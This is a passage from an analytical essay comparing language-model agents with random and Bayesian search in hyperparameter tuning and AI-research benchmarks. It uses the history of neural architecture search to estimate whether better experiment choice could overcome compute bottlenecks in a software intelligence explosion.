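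Seven of the eight data sets were uninformative because the default, the advisor and TPE all did about equally well on them. On the eighth, a vehicle classification task, random search reached 82.4% on the test data, while the advisor reached 73.3%, slightly below the default. The advisor kept proposing sensible settings close to where it started, and increasing its budget from 12 trials to 40 did not help. The confined agent in autoresearch behaved similarly. Results on the vehicle data varied across a panel of seven language models, so a stronger model may avoid the problem.

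### Five attempts on thirty repositories

Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, obtained a much better result for agents. They collected 30 machine-learning repositories and let each method change the hyperparameters five times, using about a tenth of the original training budget per run. The agents could read the logs and a description of the task. The classical methods received only past settings and scores. If *b* is the repository's baseline result, *a* the reference result from the paper or repository and *s* the method's result, the score is

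$$\frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 |
| Random search | −0.034 |
| TPE | −0.113 |

The comparison is unfair to random search because Huai and colleagues scored the result of the fifth change rather than the best of the five. The fifth random draw is independent of the first four, so the score reflects a single random sample rather than a random search. An agent can avoid this problem by returning to its best settings for the last run. TPE may also have had no chance to learn. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that TPE in Optuna makes ten random draws before using its model, and here it had only five trials.

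Another part of the study is better evidence that agents learn from results. Huai and colleagues withheld the scores and logs of earlier changes from Qwen3-32B but still gave it the baseline result and the task description. Its average improvement over the baseline fell from 0.148 to 0.052, so about two-thirds of this model's improvement depended on having access to the results of its own experiments.

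The score also depended on the software around the model. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 in the benchmark's own software but 0.332 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The researchers ran each commercial model only once, so part of that difference may be chance.

### An agent that can consult a statistical model

In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a Bayesian optimization program as a tool. Their agent, Sara, can ask the program for predictions or proposals, narrow the ranges of the settings and change the acquisition function, but Sara makes the final choice. In Centaur, by contrast, a fixed schedule determines when the language model gets a turn.

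The comparison gave every method the same number of trials and repeated each search ten times. Ax is a standard Bayesian optimization package from Meta, where most of the team worked. Sobol sampling spreads its trials evenly over the search space without learning from them. The table shows the median distance from the best known result, so lower is better.

| Problem | Sobol | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara, Opus 4.8 | Sara, GPT-5.5 |
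|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Airlines data | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Neural network, Covertype data | 10.40 | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Neural network, Dionis data | 12.52 | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 | 2.42 |
| Simulated Heck reaction | 64.29 | 2.25 | 24.58 | 39.04 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Disguised Ackley function, 10 settings | 19.32 | 4.33 | 17.37 | 11.72 | 4.00 | 3.54 |

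On the neural networks, Sara did much better than Sobol sampling and somewhat better than Ax. The last two rows help explain why. LLAMBO, which had the same description of the chemical reaction as Sara but no separate statistical model, started well and then stalled. On the Ackley function, a standard test problem, the researchers gave no description and disguised the settings, and Sara with Opus 4.8 did about as well as Ax. When they withheld the descriptions of other problems, Sara again improved at about the same rate as Ax. Its advantage therefore came mainly from having information about the problem, while the Bayesian program did most of the refining.

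The chemistry tests may exaggerate the value of this knowledge. The researchers built the simulated reactions to resemble well-known ones, so a language model's textbook knowledge was likely to lead it toward good settings. Language models may also remember public benchmarks. A version of Sara without the Bayesian tools recognized some standard test functions from the pattern of scores, even though the team had renamed the settings and moved the best point.

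Centaur, which won on autoresearch, did worse than Sobol sampling on two of the three neural-network problems. Brunzema and colleagues suggest it adapts too slowly, because it starts with trials chosen by CMA-ES alone and then consults the language model only at a fixed rate. Its earlier success came from a single task with nearly 300 trials per search, so it may not be a good general method.

These studies used some models newer than those in the autoresearch comparison, but they confined the agents to fixed lists of settings and counted trials rather than total compute. As of October 2026, no published test appeared to have given a code-editing agent with a model newer than Opus 4.6 the same total compute as random or classical search.

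### Rewriting the training algorithm

Chi and colleagues tested newer models on open-ended code editing, but without a search baseline. Their AI4AI-Bench contains ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training or model-building procedure. An agent has four hours on a B300 GPU to improve the code and can check its ideas with a quick approximate score. The researchers then run the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measure the result with an evaluation the agent could not access. This avoids a weakness of autoresearch, which uses the same score to guide the search and to judge the final result.

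The benchmark gives 0.1 for matching the repository's own code and 1 for a perfect result. A submission that beats the original code scores

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\text{improvement over the original code}}{\text{distance from the original code to a perfect result}}$$

Chi and colleagues tested six language models at various levels of reasoning effort, 29 combinations in all. The average score was 0.166, and 124 of the 290 attempts scored below the original code. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of any model, 0.250. Scores were low partly because a full score requires a perfect result, which is often out of reach. For example, one task trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems, and the model would have to solve every one to earn a full score.

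| Task | Original code | Best of 29 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Solving Sokoban puzzles, share solved | 17.0% | 100% |
| Removing 70% of a language model's weights, perplexity | 53.4 | 13.0 |
| Following written instructions, accuracy | 42.4% | 62.2% |
| Averaging 72 image networks, accuracy | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| Writing code, share of attempts correct | 12.7% | 13.8% |

Two tasks account for much of the improvement. The average over all attempts was about 0.34 on Sokoban and 0.33 on weight removal, but about 0.12 on the other eight tasks combined. On Sokoban, the agents with perfect scores replaced reinforcement learning with imitation, a change that no list of hyperparameters would have included. They generated puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the network to copy those moves.

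The weight-removal result is less impressive than it looks because part of the gain came from using more compute. The original procedure removes weights in a single pass with no training. One submission that reached a perplexity of about 13 added two rounds of training in which the reduced network learned from the original network. Both programs could run for up to 12 hours, but the original code stopped after its single pass.

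Submissions that changed how the model learns, for example by altering its loss or update rule, averaged 0.226. Those that changed only things like hyperparameters or training length averaged 0.126. Without Sokoban, the gap shrinks, with averages of 0.182 and 0.128. Chi and colleagues caution that stronger systems changed how the model learns more often, so the gap does not measure the benefit of attempting such changes. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that made these changes from 8% to 64%.

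The benchmark compares agents with the repository's unmodified code, so it cannot show that they choose experiments better than a simpler program would. TPE might also have improved several of the repositories in the same four hours. It is similarly unclear how much language models contributed to the results of ASI-Arch, a 2025 system in which they designed new attention layers. Its developers reported 1,773 experiments, 20,000 GPU-hours and 106 state-of-the-art designs. Some of those designs may owe their scores to luck or lose their lead in larger networks. Measuring the language models' contribution would require using the same compute to test random changes to the same starting network.

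In one submission to AI4AI-Bench, the agent found a much faster way to score candidates, which only people had done in the earlier searches. The task was to combine 72 trained image networks into one by averaging their weights. Testing one combination took about 190 seconds. The agent packed the relevant weights into a single matrix in GPU memory and kept the processed test images there too, which cut the time to 0.38 seconds, a factor of 500. It then compared several ways of choosing the combination. It also tried a different approximate score, found that it ranked candidates unreliably, and recorded the failure.

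## What the record can show about automating AI research

Architecture searches always ran on a limited supply of compute. A similar limit is central to a dispute about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. With the same number of chips, they could do far more thinking than human researchers do, but they could not run many more experiments of the same size. Some forecasters expect better experiments to make up for this, and others expect compute to hold progress back. They therefore disagree about the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms, those algorithms make the systems better researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without extra hardware.

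### The dispute over compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is an essay by Tom Davidson, who had earlier argued with Daniel Eth that such an explosion was possible. It puts the main objection in terms of a standard formula from economics:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the pace of progress, *K* is research compute, *L* is cognitive labour, and *α* is the weight given to compute. *Y*, *K* and *L* all start at 1. The parameter *ρ* determines how well labour can replace compute. If *ρ* is negative, *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed *α*<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>. With *α* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −0.4, a value estimated from American manufacturing, unlimited labour would make progress only 5.7 times as fast. With *ρ* = −0.2 the ceiling is 32, and with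 *ρ* = 0 there is no ceiling.

Forethought considers estimates from factories a poor guide. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. AI researchers could also design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop bad ones early. The essay puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0 and gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion, defined as software improvements in under a year that are worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

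Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour replaces compute at four AI companies. The optimistic premise, as they state it, is that labour can substitute for a larger number of experiments "via more careful experimental design or selection of experiments". Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*). If it is above 1, labour can replace compute without limit.

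Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw compute and about zero when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models. The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and both rest on only 27 observations. The estimate near zero is especially fragile because they had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which, as they acknowledge, fixes the number of frontier experiments.

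Other forecasters discuss the same question in terms of research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* calls taste a "compute efficiency multiplier" and quotes a warning from the forecast *AI 2027* that without better selection of experiments, "we'd hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks". The later AI Futures Model has a phase in which superhuman taste speeds up research further, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR's own model does not separate taste from engineering. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out limits on experimental compute.

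Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the question as a threshold. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. The best recent evidence was a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic staff, spread over 16 points:

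$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Reaching the threshold of 15% per point would have taken a gain of about 9.4 times (1.15¹⁶). Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help more where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, than in designing architectures. They name a lack of taste as a possible bottleneck but leave modelling it to future work.

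Forethought's essay does not mention architecture search, and Cunningham and colleagues cite no paper on it, so neither argument depends on the comparison. It is still worth making because architecture search provides direct measurements of the savings from better choices, which the economic models lack.

### Splitting the fall in search costs

The table splits the compute used in two CIFAR-10 searches, Zoph and Le's 2016 search and ENAS, into the number of candidates and the compute per candidate. This split relies on the assumptions that Zoph and Le's 28 days covered one search and that ENAS scored one architecture at each step of its controller's training.

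| | Zoph and Le | ENAS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-days of search | 22,400 | 0.48 | 47,000 times less |
| Candidates scored | 12,800 | 620,000 | 48 times more |
| GPU time per candidate | 42 hours | 0.07 seconds | 2.3 million times less |

Before rounding, the two parts combine as follows:

2.26 million ÷ 48.4 ≈ 47,000

ENAS tried more candidates than the earlier search, so the saving did not come from running fewer trials. The search strategy also hardly changed, since both searches trained a controller with REINFORCE.

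A candidate scored in 0.07 seconds with borrowed weights is a much weaker experiment than one trained for 42 hours, so counting training epochs is fairer. Zoph and Le's candidates trained for 640,000 epochs in total, and ENAS's shared network trained for 310, about 2,065 times fewer. GPU time per epoch fell from about 50 minutes to just over two, a factor of 23, and the two factors again multiply to about 47,000. Weight sharing explains the drop in epochs, while faster chips and different networks probably explain most of the drop in time per epoch.

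These figures are rough. The searches used different hardware and search spaces, and ENAS benefited from a cell space that people had designed after Zoph and Le's search. If that search took two weeks instead of four, every saving in GPU time is half as large. The table also leaves out final training. DARTS needed 1.5 GPU-days to train its winning network, and adding the same amount to ENAS would raise its total to about 2 GPU-days and reduce the overall saving to about 11,000-fold.

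Human researchers invented weight sharing and the other ways of scoring candidate architectures with less compute. The search programs that used these methods could not have found them, because their search spaces contained only architectures.

This matters for the dispute because Forethought's list of what AI researchers could do includes smaller trials and early stopping as well as better ideas. In the history of architecture search, reducing the compute per trial saved much more than choosing better architectures to try. A language-model agent can work on both, as the 500-fold faster test in AI4AI-Bench showed. But that speed-up was easy to check. Weight sharing was a bigger conceptual step, and researchers needed further work to find out how unreliable its scores were.

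### How much better choices can save

Where the evaluation method stayed the same, the number of random trials that one chosen trial replaced varied widely.

| Who or what chose | Task | Random trials replaced by one chosen trial |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Tuning deep belief networks | About 3 |
| Evolution | Easiest regression task in AutoML-Zero | 5 |
| TPE, default settings | 60 small tuning problems | 3.7 |
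| TuRBO, default settings | The same 60 problems | 22 |
| Winner of the 2020 challenge | The same 60 problems | 121 |

The size of these factors depends partly on the target. If a fraction *q* of candidates is good enough, random search needs 1/*q* trials on average to find one. Even a perfect chooser needs one trial, so the largest possible saving from better choice is

$$\frac{1/q}{1} = \frac{1}{q}$$

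In the DARTS search space, about one random architecture in five or six matches the published DARTS cell in a single training run. Random search therefore needs about six trials on average to reach that target. Any program needs at least one trial, so no program, however intelligent, could cut the number of trials by more than a factor of about six. When the target is one of the dozen best architectures in NAS-Bench-101, the limit is a factor of about 50,000.

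The same reasoning gives a rough limit for research on language models. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 published changes to the Transformer, and only two remained significant improvements after correction for multiple testing. Somebody who tried the 19 in random order would reach one of those two after

$$\frac{19+1}{2+1} \approx 6.7$$

tests on average. Perfect taste would find one immediately, so it would save a factor of about seven. That is a rough estimate from a small sample, and one of the two changes later failed in a larger model. It also covers only the choice among existing proposals. A researcher who thought of much better proposals could save more than this.

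### The analogy and its weak points

The pessimistic argument from architecture search has three premises:

1. Search programs chose experiments under a limit on compute, as AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would.
2. Better choices saved little compared with cheaper evaluation.
3. The reasons for this also apply to AI systems that do research.

If all three hold, better choice of experiments will do little to make up for scarce compute.

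The premise about limited compute is sound, but it omits the feedback that makes the forecasts dramatic. In a software intelligence explosion, each improvement would go into the system that picks the next experiment. In architecture search, a better image network did not make the next search program any better at choosing what to try, so the history of the field does not test that feedback.

Choosing candidates carefully saved little in the best-known searches, but in hyperparameter tuning it saved as much as a factor of 121. The searches saved little this way partly because researchers focused on reducing the compute each evaluation took, which was the obvious obstacle. After that, they had less reason to reduce the number of candidates they evaluated.

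Most of the doubt concerns the third premise, because several causes of the poor results were specific to the early searches. One was that they lacked prior knowledge, which language models have. But prior knowledge mostly gave agents that tuned hyperparameters a head start, and people who knew the literature well invented the Transformer modifications that failed. Prior knowledge helps to avoid bad candidates, but it may help much less once everybody working on a problem has it.

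The search spaces were also narrow, and accuracy on the benchmarks was already close to its limit. In the DARTS space, even a perfect pick of the best of 1,000 random architectures would gain only about 0.65 percentage points over the average. Research on large models seems to have more room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. Poor results on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence that choosing experiments better would gain little in a field that is still improving this fast.

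Early search programs also reduced most experiments to one score. *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into the number of experiments, the insight gained from each and the quality of exploration. Zoph and Le's controller got very little insight from each experiment, while the RegNet researchers got much more by looking for patterns across hundreds of random networks. An agent that reads logs and forms hypotheses could in principle do the same. The record of architecture search therefore probably understates what a good researcher can learn from a given amount of compute.

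### Limits that any researcher would face

Other difficulties do not depend on how intelligent the chooser is. Training is noisy, and a researcher who correctly guesses that one design is better still has to confirm it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two designs at the usual 5% threshold, each needs about

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

training runs, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. In the DARTS space *s* is about 0.12 points, so confirming a difference of 0.1 points takes about 23 runs of each design. Taste can reduce this burden by picking ideas with larger effects, since an effect twice as large needs a quarter of the runs. It cannot remove the noise.

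Results from small trials can also fail to hold at larger scales. Whitfill and Wu use a factor *x* to represent the benefit of extrapolating from small experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier compute predicted frontier results accurately, *x* would be 1,000. In architecture search, low-compute scores were good enough to eliminate many bad candidates but often failed to rank the best ones correctly, and the Evolved Transformer's advantage disappeared in larger networks. A realistic *x* for choosing a frontier design may therefore be much smaller than the ratio of frontier compute to experimental compute.

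Some improvements may not be visible in small trials at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress has been worth 2.5 times per year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. They illustrate the extreme case with

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. If real progress resembles this even partly, excellent taste would produce ideas that a laboratory could not yet use or properly test.

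Forethought reasonably replies that training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips over ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck claim. But laboratories' compute kept growing throughout, so it doesn't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

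Evaluation also still takes a lot of compute. Weight sharing made search so efficient that training the final network took more compute than the search itself. Similarly, agents could cut the compute needed for small experiments in AI research to almost nothing, and large confirmatory runs would then use most of the total.

### What multiplier the evidence supports

If choosing experiments better makes each one worth *m* ordinary ones, the effect in Forethought's formula is the same as multiplying *K* by *m*, so the ceiling on the pace of progress becomes *m* × *α*<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>. With the manufacturing value of *ρ*, an *m* of 7 would raise the ceiling from about 6 times today's pace to about 40 times.

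That would be an enormous change, but it would happen once. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the reported gain over 16 index points fell short of the threshold by a factor of 9.4/4, or about 2.3. If other gains continued at 9% per point, better choice of experiments would have to contribute another factor of 2.3 in each later stretch of 16 points. Even if a sevenfold improvement multiplied all research effort, it would cover the shortfall for only two such stretches. For acceleration to continue, the choice of experiments would have to keep improving, or researchers would have to keep finding more efficient ways to run them.

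The size of *m* that past searches support depends on the kind of research.

| Research task | Plausible saving in trials from better choice |
|---|---|
| Tuning a few settings with a reliable score | About 4 to 120 times, compared with random search for a demanding target |
| Picking an architecture from a space that people have already refined | At most about 6 times for a result as good as DARTS's |
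| Choosing among published changes to a language model | At most about 7 times, on one small sample |
| Inventing new training methods | Unknown |

Human researchers already choose experiments much better than chance, so AI systems would gain less over them than the comparisons with random search suggest. For ordinary research on architectures and training, a two- or threefold gain in experiment efficiency over current practice seems plausible to me on this evidence, but nothing in it supports a hundredfold gain. Larger gains are most believable where there are many trials and results are easy to verify, as in tuning or making code run faster.

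There is some evidence that AI can do open-ended research, but no measurement of how much it improves experiment efficiency. Anthropic reports that teams of Claude agents outperformed human researchers on a well-specified alignment problem, but considers human judgement most necessary for vaguer and riskier projects. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a test from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This win rate does not measure how much compute the better decisions would have saved.

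Laboratories could measure that directly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call for tests such as randomized compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Research on architecture search offers a simpler control, which is random selection. A laboratory could collect a list of proposed experiments and run three sets with equal compute: one chosen by an agent, one by human researchers and one at random. The random set would show how many of the proposals were good to begin with, a figure that most early papers on architecture search left out.
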